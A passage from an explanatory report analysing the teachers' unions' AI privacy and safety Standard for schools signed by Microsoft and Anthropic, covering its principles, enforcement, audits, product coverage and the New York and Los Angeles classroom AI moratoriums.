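Some of this overlaps with the companies' duties, since Principle 2 restricts behavioural tracking and the use of biometric data to infer emotion. But under the standard, a company may still sell software that recommends placing a pupil in a lower ability group if a person can review the recommendation. Teachers depend on training to know not to rely on such recommendations, and the number of people who have had that training is unknown. A district that wants a firm ban would have to write one into its own rules.

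Several other parts of Principle 4 do bind companies directly. Companies may not offer features designed to simulate friendship, create emotional dependence, draw out sensitive information or keep pupils online longer than a task requires. This rules out AI companions. Because the test is what a feature is designed to do, a pupil's attachment to an ordinary homework chatbot is not in itself a breach.

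Schools must be able to switch off any feature that lets AI take actions for pupils, such as sending messages, submitting work or buying things. If the action has consequences outside the company's own systems, the feature must be off for pupils until an administrator turns it on. For example, a tool that submits homework to another company's website would start switched off, while one that submits it within its maker's own system might start switched on.

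The contract is more lenient about mistakes. A company may not knowingly build a system that produces false or misleading material, but a wrong answer isn't a breach if the company has reasonable safeguards and corrects serious problems once it learns of them. It must tell users when they are dealing with AI and warn them that the answers may be wrong. It must also evaluate its protections against content on subjects such as suicide, sexual abuse and violence, and publish a plain-language account of how its products work, what data the models were trained on and how they tend to fail.

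### Security, families and fairness

Principle 6 and its technical addendum require companies to encrypt data, restrict access to staff who need it for their jobs, and end a departing employee's access within 24 hours. Every year, an independent tester must try to break into their systems. Companies have 30 days to fix serious weaknesses and 90 days to fix moderate ones. Contractors that handle the data must meet the same standards, and the company is responsible if one of them causes a breach.

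Principle 7 promises "meaningful consent", but its provisions are about information. Within 90 days of signing, a company must produce a plain-language guide to its products, answers to common questions and other explanatory material for teachers and families. The deadline is 6 December 2026 for Microsoft and 8 February 2027 for Anthropic. The academy can comment on drafts, and the company must consider the comments in good faith but doesn't have to accept them. The finished guides don't count as promises about the product, so a parent can't rely on them in a dispute.

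Parents who want to know what data a product holds on their child will often have to ask the school. The company must run its own inquiry process only when it is a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles data on the school's instructions and only has to help the school answer. In the contract, Microsoft describes itself as a processor.

Principle 8 requires products to work with screen readers and keyboard controls, and to offer captions, dictation and translation. If a district pays for a service, all its pupils and teachers must get the same features. Companies must also test their tools on different groups of pupils. A tool that works materially worse for pupils of colour, disabled pupils or those learning English can still go on sale if the company discloses the problem and presents a plan to fix it.

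The equity study could put more pressure on companies. Within 12 months, each must fund independent, peer-reviewed research into how AI products used in schools perform for different groups. The academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. The company may advise them but can't edit or delay their findings. The researchers may use public data, authorised studies, aggregate findings or artificial data. The requirement doesn't itself authorise the company to use Covered Data, so the researchers may have to recruit schools and get permission to study how real pupils use the tools.

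### New features and leaving a company

Under Principle 9, a company may not activate a feature that collects new data, acts on its own in new ways or materially changes how the AI works unless it notifies the district and lets the district manage the settings. The company can give notice by email, through an administrator's page or on a website. The district doesn't have to approve each feature beforehand, so an administrator who misses the notice could find a new feature already running. The academy's checklist refers to "required 30-day notices", but Principle 9 sets no such period.

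A district can export its data at any time, free of charge, in a format that other software can read. If the Standard ends for any reason, the company must allow at least 30 more days for export before it deletes the data. It may not put up technical or contractual barriers that make switching materially harder or more expensive.

The contract contradicts itself on how long the company must report data breaches after the agreement ends. Principle 9 requires the company to report a breach for as long as it or a contractor holds the data or can access it, but Principle 10 ends that duty after two years or when the company no longer holds any data, "whichever occurs first".

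Suppose an agreement ends in June 2028 and the company keeps a pupil's file for a long legal case. If hackers steal the file in August 2030, Principle 9 requires the company to tell the district, while under Principle 10 that duty expired two months earlier. The contract's guiding rule, to protect students when in doubt, supports Principle 9. But the company could argue that Principle 10's fixed time limit is the more specific term.

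This may be a drafting error. The preceding clause, on deletion, uses the same two-year formula but ends with "whichever occurs later". Changing "first" to "later" in the breach clause would remove the conflict. Sparks called the breach duty permanent, but neither principle makes it permanent. Microsoft's fact sheet on the Standard states only that breach duties continue after the contract ends, which avoids the problem.

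### What the Standard adds to federal law

FERPA was passed in 1974 and, as Weingarten said in the AFT's announcement, "never envisioned the advent of AI". Still, the Standard repeats some of what FERPA and COPPA already require.

| Subject | FERPA and COPPA | The Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | FERPA: students' education records; COPPA: children under 13 online | students of any age, teachers and administrators |
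| Use of identifiable data | FERPA: a school's contractor may use records only for the purpose the school shared them for | only to deliver the service, with exceptions for safety and legal duties |
| AI training on de-identified data | FERPA doesn't restrict it if nobody could reasonably identify a student | banned, apart from the safety exception |
| Deletion | COPPA: no longer than reasonably necessary, and parents can ask for deletion; FERPA: no general deadline for a school's contractors | within 180 days of the district starting it |
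| Notice of a breach | neither law sets a deadline for telling the school | within 72 hours |
| AI companions and automated actions | neither law has specific rules | companions banned; pupils' external actions off by default |

The ban on training with de-identified data is probably the most important addition. FERPA lets a company use pupils' essays to build better products if it has properly removed the pupils' identities, but the Standard still bans training a model on that text. The protection therefore no longer depends on how well the company removed the names. COPPA partly addresses this problem for younger children. The Federal Trade Commission said in 2025 that a company needs separate parental consent before it passes a child's data to another company for AI training.

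The Standard adds much less on parental consent. If a company is a processor, the district must get any consent COPPA requires for pupils under 13, or switch off the products that need it. The company must provide a way to record which children have consent. For pupils aged 13 and over, the Standard gives parents no new right to refuse.

The AFT also justified the agreement by citing "the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules" for AI in schools. It overlooked state privacy laws that cover AI products along with other software. New York, where the academy is based, already bans companies from selling pupils' identifiable data or using it for marketing, and requires encryption. New York districts therefore gain less from the Standard's rules on these matters than districts in states with weaker laws. The rules on AI training, companions and automated actions are more likely to be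 new to both groups of districts.

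## How the standard is enforced and which companies and products it covers

A company that signs the Standard makes its promises to the academy. A school district can enforce them only once they are part of its own agreement with the company. The National Academy for AI Instruction's contract with Microsoft sets out three steps:

1. The district asks the company for the Standard's protections. It can ask at any time, and the company must have a simple process for these requests within 90 days of signing.
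2. The company works "diligently" to add the protections to the district's privacy agreement, licence or addendum. The wording can differ from the Standard's if the protections are at least as strong.
3. The district can then enforce the terms itself. If the company commits a material (serious) breach and doesn't fix it, the district can end the agreement, and it can seek damages.

The ten principles bind a company only for products it supplies to a customer "who has opted in", so a district that never asks for them gets much less protection. Even the academy may have no grounds to complain about how the company treats pupils in those districts.

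The Standard gives a district only the remedies available under its own agreement or the law. Michael Mulgrew of the UFT said in the AFT's September release that districts could now "seek damages from bad actors who break the rules", but software licences often cap what a supplier has to pay. A district with a low cap could win its case and recover little, unless it negotiates a higher cap when it adds the new terms.

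Districts also need to check which terms they are getting. Companies must offer the Standard's "substantive" protections, but the contract does not list them. The ban on training AI with school data is clearly one. Access to the yearly security test results may not be, because under the contract companies give those results to the academy. A district that wants them should ask for them specifically.

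### What the academy can do about a breach

The academy's own powers come from Principle 5. If it believes a company has broken the Standard, it must first hold private talks in which both sides look for a remedy in good faith.

The company then has a "reasonable" time to fix the problem, with no fixed number of days. The length depends on how complex the problem is, how much risk it creates and how long a repair takes to build and test. The academy can't remove a company just because a repair is unfinished, as long as the company has started and keeps working on it.

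If the two sides disagree about whether a breach happened, how long the repair should take or whether it worked, senior people from each side must discuss it before the academy can go further. The contract doesn't provide for an arbitrator.

If a material or repeated breach remains unresolved after that, the academy or the AFT can revoke the company's participation in the Standard. The company must then immediately stop presenting itself as a participant. It faces no automatic fine, but it still owes the protections to every district that has already written them into its agreement.

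The academy may announce the revocation and, where appropriate, describe the reason in general terms. The announcement must be accurate, leave out confidential information and not treat a disputed matter as settled. The company gets at least five business days to comment on a draft, unless the academy has to speak sooner to prevent serious harm. The company must then post the academy's statement on its public "trust page", where it must also list its certificates, recent audit summaries and known security incidents affecting schools.

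In an emergency, the academy can go straight to court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something. It can do this to prevent continuing serious harm, unlawful use of data, banned AI training or a serious threat to pupils' safety. The AFT and any district that has adopted the terms can do the same. This is probably the academy's most useful power, because a judge can act in days and the company doesn't get to decide whether its own repair is good enough.

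The academy can also sue for actual damages, but it would usually have little to claim. If a company misused pupils' essays, the pupils and their district would suffer most of the harm.

#### Two kinds of breach

The process works better for faults that a company can repair, such as a missing caption or a broken deletion button, than for banned training. If a company has already trained a chatbot on pupils' essays, deleting the essays doesn't undo the training, and the contract doesn't specify whether the company must retrain or destroy the model. The academy would have to negotiate either remedy or ask a court to order it.

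The consequence is clearer when a company doesn't supply a required disclosure or evaluation. That is automatically a material breach, and the academy can pause or refuse the product after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. This power covers only the academy's own use of AI, so the academy can't stop schools run by others from using a product. Microsoft's fact sheet therefore goes further than the contract when it summarises Principle 5 as a rule that companies fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended".

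#### Who pays if someone sues the academy

If a district or a user sues the academy or the AFT over harm arising directly from a covered product, Principle 5 also requires the company that made the product to defend the case and pay any damages. In return, the company controls the defence and any settlement.

The academy has good reason to want this protection, since it has about $4.6 million a year in pledges and could not survive a large judgment over software it neither built nor ran. But the arrangement could be awkward if a parent argued that the academy should have noticed a violation and withdrawn its seal, because the company accused of the violation would be running the academy's defence. If that company were Microsoft, it would also be the academy's largest donor. The contract gives districts no matching protection, so a district facing the same lawsuit would depend on whatever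 its own licence provides.

#### Duties that only the academy can enforce

Districts that adopt the Standard still can't enforce its requirements that companies publish plain-language guides for families and pay for an independent study of how AI products work for different groups of pupils. If a company publishes a useless guide or never pays for the study, only the academy or the AFT can object, and they must use the procedure in Principle 5.

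The study benefits schools everywhere, so it makes some sense for one body to oversee it. The rule on guides is harder to defend, since a district will often be the first to know that parents can't understand a guide.

All this checking will take staff. The contract requires the academy's privacy officer to confirm 25 items before the academy itself uses a product with real data, and to review a further list every year. The officer's name was blank in the copy Microsoft signed, and the two sides had until 6 December 2026 to fill it in.

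### What the auditors check

Brad Smith of Microsoft told Sparks that the agreement needed to "have teeth", including provisions for audits. *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the Standard as requiring outside audits for compliance. The audits in Principle 5 are narrower than this suggests, because they lead to general certificates in security, privacy and management. The contract doesn't require an outside auditor to test whether a company has trained a model on pupils' data.

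| Certificate | What it concerns | Microsoft's position when it signed |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | whether security controls worked over a period, as judged by an outside accountant | renewed on 30 September 2025, with a "bridge letter" to cover the time up to August 2026 |
| ISO 27001 | managing information security | valid until 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 27701 | managing personal data | valid until 28 July 2027 |
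| ISO 42001 | managing AI systems | not yet obtained; target of 31 December 2027 |
| FedRAMP Moderate | security of cloud services used by the federal government | not available for its education products; required only for some customers and uses |

ISO 42001 is the only certificate in the table designed for AI, and Microsoft didn't have it when it signed the contract. The contract allows this if the company is working towards the certificate and gives a target date. Microsoft's date is almost 16 months into a two-year agreement, so the company could meet it and still lack the certificate for about two-thirds of the term.

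The SOC 2 entry has a smaller gap. Microsoft's bridge letter, its own assurance about the time since its last audit, expired about a week before the company signed. The next annual report was due around the end of that month.

The academy mostly has to rely on a company's word that it is following the training ban. It can ask for a yearly statement signed by a senior officer, and for records of how the company used data under the safety exception. Companies must also log access to school data, but only have to keep those logs for 180 days. If a whistleblower came forward after a year, the logs that could confirm their account might already have been deleted.

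A false statement signed by a named executive would be a serious matter in court, which gives companies a reason to be careful, but the signature doesn't help anyone discover that the statement is false.

### Which products count

The Standard covers generative AI services and features "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators, when users sign in under an agreement between the company and their school or district. It does not cover general products for office work, communication, search or software development, even when a school has paid for them.

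This could leave out much of the AI that teachers and pupils use. The standard covers a lesson planner made for schools but probably not a general-purpose assistant, although a teacher may paste the same pupil's essay into either. Teachers at the academy's first workshops practised on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the academy may have trained them on software that its own standard doesn't cover.

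The word "features" widens the definition somewhat, because a tool made for schools can count even if it is part of a general program. Speaker Coach, for example, must fall within the definition, because Microsoft needed an exemption for it. Other products are harder to classify. Sparks describes Learning Zone, which gives teachers a live view of what pupils are doing, and Copilot Notebooks, a workspace based on students' own materials. Learning Zone looks like a school product, but Microsoft could argue that Copilot Notebooks is general software because it also offers it to businesses.

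The contract has no list of covered products to settle such cases. It has a space for a product's name and version, but only for products the academy itself uses. A district that adopts the Standard should therefore name every product it wants covered in its own agreement. General software is still subject to federal and state privacy laws and any data agreement the district already has.

The Standard covers other companies' products only if those companies sign it too. Sparks's summary of the Microsoft deal includes data handled by outside vendors "like Khanmigo or PowerSchool". The contract covers vendors when they process data for Microsoft as contractors. If a district buys a tutoring program directly from another company, that company hasn't promised anything under the Standard, even if its program runs on a signatory's AI model.

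### How long the promises last

The contract has two different rules on how long it lasts. Part I sets a two-year term, which for Microsoft ends in September 2028, and renewal requires written agreement from both sides. Part II ties the agreement's length to the term in "the applicable service agreement", which could be shorter or longer. The contract doesn't specify which part prevails.

The difference may not matter much, because Part II also lets a company leave on 60 days' written notice. If Microsoft gave notice on 7 December 2026, it could leave by 5 February 2027, five months after signing. It would still be banned from selling or training on school data it had already received. Most of its other duties to the academy would end, including the yearly statement and the equity study, which might not have started by then.

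A district that has put the protections in its own agreement is in a stronger position. Under the contract, those terms survive if the academy expels a company. The contract has no equivalent clause for a company that leaves by choice, but the terms should still last as long as the district's agreement, because they are part of it. A careful district would add a line to confirm this. Districts have little to gain by waiting, since a company that has left the Standard no longer has to offer it to new customers.

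### Which companies have signed

Smith and Randi Weingarten signed the first agreement on 7 September 2026 and announced it with Mulgrew two days later at the UFT's headquarters. Microsoft made the terms available to districts on 1 November, about five weeks before the contract required it to. K-12 Dive reported that districts could add the terms to a current contract without renewing or renegotiating it.

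Accounts conflict over whether districts must act to get the protections. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports Smith as saying that they would take effect on 1 November in every district Microsoft works with, even if the district took no action. ABC News reports him saying much the same. Yet the contract makes the terms available "upon request", and Microsoft's fact sheet describes them as something districts "can add".

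Both could be true if Microsoft now treats all schools' data in the same way but gives legal rights only to districts that ask. Pupils in the other districts would still benefit if nobody trained on their essays, even if their district couldn't sue. But Microsoft could change a voluntary practice much more easily than a contract, so a district that wants to rely on the protections should send in the request.

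#### Anthropic's agreement

Anthropic signed next, in an agreement the unions announced on 10 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) reports, citing the AFT, that the Standard automatically applies to the company's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. The AFT said in its announcement that the Standard reaches "thousands" of schools.

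Anthropic's 29-page contract and Microsoft's 31-page contract are very similar, with the same preamble, definitions, two-year term and opening to the training ban. Most differences between companies are in the addenda, which hold product details, certificates and exceptions. Microsoft's addenda contain the late ISO 42001 date, the exemption for its public-speaking tools and a long description of its role as a processor, which may account for the two extra pages.

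Anthropic's contract has the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's. It offers the protections to districts "upon request" and applies the principles to customers who have opted in. The automatic coverage that the AFT describes therefore needs some other basis, such as a change to Anthropic's standard terms for schools. *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) is closer to the contract in its summary line, which states that Anthropic "will allow" districts more protections. A district with an existing agreement should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the Standard is now part of it.

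Automatic coverage would be easier for Anthropic than for Microsoft, because Anthropic's school product is only months old and it can update one set of terms for everyone. Microsoft has sold to schools for decades and has many older licences.

#### The companies that haven't signed

OpenAI, the academy's second-largest donor, doesn't appear to have signed. NJTODAY.NEWS mentions it only as a partner in the academy. In September, Weingarten told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness", and OpenAI confirmed to the Associated Press that it was discussing an agreement. Anthropic's agreement followed two months later. The contract uses one of OpenAI's services as its example of AI that stores no prompts or answers, which suggests that the Standard's drafters expected the company to take part.

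Google matters more because it is the dominant supplier of technology to American schools. Weingarten contacted the company before the September announcement, hoping it would sign. Google didn't tell the Associated Press whether it planned to offer similar protections, and no agreement has followed.

It's also hard to find out which districts have adopted the terms. Microsoft's fact sheet doesn't name any, and no district appears to have announced adding them to its Microsoft agreement. Companies don't have to publish a list, though one would help parents, as well as small districts that want to copy the wording another district has negotiated.

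### Teachers who signed up on their own

Claude for Teachers shows why it matters who holds the agreement. Anthropic launched it in July 2026 as a free version of its Claude assistant for verified American K–12 educators. At first, only individuals could sign up. TCEA, a Texas association for technology in education, noted that the individual plan gave districts no central control over members. It also advised teachers to think carefully before uploading employment documents to verify their identity.

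A post published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, was more sharply critical. It objected that Anthropic was encouraging teachers to "upload student rosters, diagnostic data, and attendance", and mocked Weingarten for welcoming the launch. She had said in Anthropic's news release that the union was working with the company on a "Gold Standard" for privacy. The standard was still being negotiated then, and Anthropic did not sign it until nearly four months later.

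Anthropic warned in August that uploading pupils' work might need the district's approval under FERPA, probably because of individual accounts. The law's exception for contractors depends on the school's direct control, and the district may not know about an account that a teacher opens alone.

Anthropic then released a version for districts. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, administrators manage the accounts, and the district holds the terms and the privacy agreement. Teachers who have already verified with a district email address move into the district's account. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), which took effect on 28 August, adds terms for public schools and districts.

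A district account gives the district control that it lacks over individual accounts, but it doesn't make every upload lawful. FERPA still applies under the Standard, and the district still has to decide which records staff may share and for what purpose.

The Standard probably doesn't cover teachers' individual accounts, because its definitions require an agreement between the company and an educational institution. Anthropic makes separate promises to teachers with these accounts on its help page, including a data processing agreement and a commitment not to train on their chats and files. But a teacher's district can't enforce the Standard for these accounts.

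| How a pupil's data reaches the AI | Does the Standard apply? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft school product, district has added the terms | yes, and the district can enforce them |
| Microsoft school product, district has not asked | Smith said yes, but the district has no contract right |
| Microsoft's general office software | probably not |
| Claude for Teachers, district account | yes, according to the AFT |
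| Claude for Teachers, individual account | probably not; Anthropic's own terms apply |
| ChatGPT or Google's Gemini | no |
| a pupil's personal account at home | no |

### Should this be a contract or a law?

Josh Golin directs Fairplay, an American non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children. In Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), he welcomed the limits on data collection and the bans on training and advertising. But he argued that the agreement leaves schools to put the contract in place and enforce it, "which they are not in a position to do". He wants Congress and the states to set rules for the whole industry, which state attorneys general would enforce and which would give families the right to sue.

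The Standard's text mostly supports him. A district can check whether captions work or a deletion request goes through, but it has no practical way to check what goes into a model's training data. Many of the country's roughly 13,000 school districts are small and have no in-house lawyer. Even a large district would hesitate to end an agreement mid-year if its teachers used the software every day.

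A regulator would have better tools. Attorneys general can demand internal documents before they bring a case, and one investigation can cover every school a company serves. Regulators have also dealt with models already trained on children's data. A 2022 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children through a diet app.

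A law would also bind companies that don't want to sign the Standard. Golin told the Associated Press that the Standard would be effective only if all AI companies joined, especially the largest, and schools also use thousands of products from smaller firms. Companies that sign can also leave the Standard on 60 days' notice, which they couldn't do with a law.

The unions don't dispute much of this. Weingarten said the Anthropic agreement came "in the almost total absence of federal and state AI regulation", and she told Modan she hoped its safeguards would one day be "embedded in law". She justifies a contract by saying that schools were already using the products and nobody else was acting.

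Congress's record supports her claim. Gioino points out that COPPA is more than two decades older than generative AI, and that the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a wider duty to protect minors, passed the Senate in 2024 but has stalled since its reintroduction in 2025. Even that bill isn't mainly about schools. Her claim is weaker for the states, some of which already restrict what companies can do with pupils' data. But getting all 50 legislatures to ban AI training on school data would have taken a long time, and the AFT got Microsoft to accept that ban in only months.

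The main disagreement is over whether the contract makes a law more or less likely, and there is no visible effect either way yet. Golin worries that it will "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking they don't need to act. This could happen, especially if companies tell legislators that a voluntary system already works. The contract could also help a law pass, because it gives legislators a tested text that two large companies have accepted, and those companies now have a reason to want the same rules for their competitors.

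The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise about privacy as a deceptive practice, so a company that advertises the Standard and ignores it risks action by the commission as well as losing the academy's seal. But someone has to discover the violation first, and a law requiring independent checks of training data would do more to detect violations than contracts or the commission's existing powers.

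The academy's Standard does not cover Google's school products unless Google signs it. On 1 December 2026, Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* reported that Democratic lawmakers had urged the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google over student safety and allegedly anticompetitive tactics that pressure schools to adopt AI. An antitrust case could stop Google from pressuring schools to accept its AI, but would not by itself bind the company to the Standard's limits on pupils' data.

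## The dispute over AI in classrooms and the union's part in it

The Standard limits what companies may do with pupils' data but does not settle whether pupils should use AI in class at all. The AFT changed its position on that question within a year of the academy's launch. It now wants to keep AI away from young children, though it trains adults to use it.

### How the AFT came to ask for limits

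Randi Weingarten was once more hopeful about AI for pupils, as the title of Fortune's *AFT president Randi Weingarten says AI can be a powerful tool* suggests. Even then, she wanted safeguards to protect children's privacy and limit misinformation, and the union had a partnership with GPTZero, whose software helps teachers spot AI-written work.

From the start, she saw training as only part of the answer. When Education Week asked her in July 2025 what teachers most urgently needed to understand about AI, she answered "Privacy". She said it was unfair to leave the problem to individual teachers, who "don't have the power to control this", and that the union needed agreements with the companies.

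The union was still defending school technology in early 2026. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney report in *An Uncomfortable Union* that in January the AFT and the NEA signed a letter from the Consortium for School Networking, an education technology group, to two senators. The letter contrasted unsupervised entertainment at home with "intentional, monitored, and carefully curated" use of technology in school. Four months later, Weingarten called children's screen use, including school technology, "a huge experiment on kids".

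She explained the change in a June 2026 column for the AFT. She described a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, the author of *The Anxious Generation*, about what phones and social media were doing to children. "That was my OMG moment," she wrote. She then read research, talked to parents and teachers, and thought about her own grandchildren.

#### The speech of 27 May 2026

The result was a ten-point plan, which Weingarten (2026), in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, presented at the National Press Club in Washington. These parts concern AI or screens:

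- no screens, including online tests, from prekindergarten to second grade without a compelling reason, such as a pupil's special needs
- no student-facing AI in elementary school, and supervision by an educator whenever older pupils use it
- no companion chatbots until at least age 16
- protection of intellectual property and academic freedom, with support for teachers to understand AI and decide how to use it in their classrooms
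- a safety and privacy standard that every company supplying AI to schools must meet
- independent research on AI and screens, with no money from the companies whose products it covers
- enough public money for schools, so that AI and vouchers don't drain their budgets
- a tax on large technology companies to help pay for harms such as lost jobs

The remaining points cover active learning, basic skills and pupils' well-being. Weingarten also connected the first of these to AI, calling active learning the antidote to cognitive offloading. A pupil who has to build something or argue a case in front of the class can't leave all the work to a chatbot.

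Much of her evidence was about screens in general. She cited an analysis by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who found that national test scores had been rising before states widely adopted school technology and often fell afterwards. She acknowledged that this was only a correlation. Schools began handing out laptops in the 2010s, well before ChatGPT, so the analysis supports her screen limits more than her ban on AI. She defended the ban mainly by arguing that young children need to build relationships and learn persistence.

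Weingarten wanted schools to shut out any company that refused the safety standard, but said she was not calling for "an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire". She said Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then "agreed in principle". Taken literally, her rule would now exclude Google and OpenAI, one of the academy's funders, if they decline to sign.

She took the argument beyond schools in her column of 20 September, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), which urged public officials to make safety as important as innovation. Five days earlier she had appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where, according to the World Socialist Web Site, the speakers ranged from Senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement with a similar name, opposes giving AI companies "undue influence over rules that govern them". A critic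 could cite that principle against the academy, which negotiated its Standard with its funders.

### What New York and Los Angeles decided

New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the country, both restricted pupils' use of AI on 2 September 2026. Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By the following summer, New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it and the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules.

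#### New York City

New York City Public Schools (2026) released its first guidance on AI on 24 March, six days after the academy's session on building agents. The guidance covered academic integrity, privacy and data security. Parents and teachers were already campaigning for a two-year pause. Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI, and to suspend existing AI products that pupils use or that mine their data.

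The city chose a shorter and narrower ban. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), nearly 600,000 pupils, from 2-K (preschool for two-year-olds) to eighth grade, may not use any software with student-facing generative AI during the 2026–27 school year. The city also bans companion chatbots in every grade.

Sparks described the ban as covering "most high schools" as well, but the district's own terms are different. High schools have limited use rather than a moratorium. Samuels, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, sets out three ways in which their pupils will meet AI:

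- All of them must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and risks, and suitable uses.
- Those on career courses may use the tools their course requires, under a teacher's supervision.
- Up to 50,000 may join one of five pilots. These include Quill, for close reading, and Edia, for mathematics, each limited to 15 or 20 minutes a week.

If two-thirds of the city's pupils are in grade eight or below, about 300,000 are in high school, and the pilots can reach roughly one in six of those high school pupils. Most of the others will probably have little or no AI in ordinary lessons, so what Sparks said is close to the rule's practical effect, though it differs from the rule itself.

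The city makes exceptions in all grades for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may still use approved AI tools for planning and administration. They may not use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour or making decisions about pupils, such as placement and promotion. In April 2027, a coalition that includes union representatives will recommend what to do next.

#### Los Angeles

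In Los Angeles, administrators imposed the restrictions without a school board vote. The board had approved a resolution on screen time in the spring, but the district's announcement, *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin's Resolution*, mentions no AI ban. In June the board voted for detailed screen limits and set up a committee to study AI. At the committee's first meeting, staff revealed that they had already blocked AI.

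The Los Angeles Unified School District confirmed to K-12 Dive that students will have no access to generative AI platforms in 2026–27 while it reviews how to use them and what safeguards it needs. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* puts the number affected at 378,000.

Some board members supported the moratorium but disliked how it came about. Nick Melvoin, who wrote the screen-time resolution, said he was "of two minds" because the decision "didn't really come from the board" (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches at the podium.

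| | AFT's plan | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual screen use by the youngest | none up to second grade | none up to second grade | none up to first grade |
| AI for younger pupils | none in elementary school | none up to eighth grade | none on district devices |
| AI for older pupils | under an educator's supervision | lessons about AI; supervised use in career courses and pilots | none on district devices |
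| Companion chatbots | none until at least 16 | none in any grade | none on district devices |
| Teachers' own use | allowed, with training | allowed for planning and administration | allowed |

Weingarten said in the AFT's September release that New York was "adopting our framework". The screen rules for the youngest children closely match hers, but both cities went further on AI than she had asked. New York extended its limits to the middle grades, and Los Angeles blocked even the supervised use by teenagers that the AFT accepts. The union can claim to be part of the movement for limits, but parents' groups had been demanding broader ones.

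#### Can a district keep AI out?

A district can block a chatbot's website fairly easily, but AI is now part of ordinary software. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, describes a complete ban as technically very difficult. In Los Angeles, filtering software called Lightspeed blocks sites and apps classed as AI tools on district laptops, and a similar system covers tablets. The block also applies when a pupil signs in to a district account at home. Pupils can still use a chatbot for homework on a personal device without signing in to that account.

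Suppliers can also make a ban harder to keep. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. The Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement. If Google keeps that condition, the district will have to choose between using Google's search engine and keeping its ban.

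### Why Mulgrew supports the moratorium

In his first response to the New York policy, Michael Mulgrew said in a UFT statement that the screen limits made sense but that the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered". He wanted the city to demand safeguards from companies before it bought their products, rather than leave schools and teachers to work out afterwards whether their software was allowed.

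A week later he addressed the ban more clearly, telling Gioino that the union did not believe AI was appropriate from kindergarten to eighth grade "at this point in time". His reason was partly privacy. He described a parent with two jobs asking what happens to a child's data, and a teacher who can't give a reassuring answer. In his view, the Standard begins to solve that problem but doesn't make the tools suitable for every age.

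Mulgrew therefore wants teachers who already have AI training to examine the materials and decide what suits each grade before the city considers lifting the moratorium. This would fill a gap in the district's review, which checks a product's privacy and security. The district still has to build up its capacity to judge bias and whether a product helps pupils learn. Experienced teachers could spot problems such as a reading tool that gives away the answer or one whose explanations are too hard for fourth graders.

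The reviewers would need evidence from classrooms as well as their own inspection of a tool, because the trials of AI tutors showed that a sensible-looking tool can fail to improve test results. If the academy trained the reviewers, some would be judging products from companies that helped pay for their training. The city could reduce this conflict of interest by including teachers trained elsewhere and publishing the reasons for each decision.

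### The arguments over AI in schools

#### Teachers must learn AI to govern its use

The AFT and the UFT argue that somebody will decide how schools use AI, and that teachers can't make that decision well unless they understand the tools. Weingarten told education reporters in June that the academy should be neither a "cheerleader" for AI nor a "detractor", according to Buyinza. Mulgrew told New York Teacher that the academy would let teachers "take control of AI".

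This argument is strong when applied to choosing and supervising tools. A teacher who has watched a chatbot invent a source is better placed to object when a district wants to buy the chatbot. But teachers also need rules or contracts that give them a vote on the purchase, and some locals are bargaining for them. Sparks reported that the St. Paul teachers' union in Minnesota had put language on AI into its new labour contract. Its president, Leah Van Dassor, welcomed tools that made her job easier as long as people still made "the deep decisions".

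#### Pupils need AI skills for work

The companies and the federal government put more weight on pupils' future jobs. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested making learning how to use AI a fourth "R", alongside reading, writing and arithmetic. Trump's 2025 order promotes AI in schools. In an August 2026 letter, his Education Department urged schools not to confuse educational technology with consumer products, but accepted that limits on devices are a local decision.

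Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology industry, made a moderate version of this case when New York announced its policy. Its president, Julie Samuels, wanted high school students to have more than an hour a week with career-related AI tools. She argued that they would enter workplaces that depend on technology and should learn to question it under a teacher's guidance. A complete ban at school could also leave pupils to learn about chatbots at home, with nobody to point out the mistakes.

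The case for AI training is much stronger for a 17-year-old than for a six-year-old. A child who started first grade in 2026 will finish high school in 2038, when today's products will probably be long gone. Even supporters of AI training aren't sure what to teach. Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan, wants schools and training programmes to prepare people for AI. But he also says in *Teaching, training, transforming* that current data doesn't clearly show how AI is changing work, and he has proposed a bill to find out which skills employers need.

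#### Schools should pause for five years

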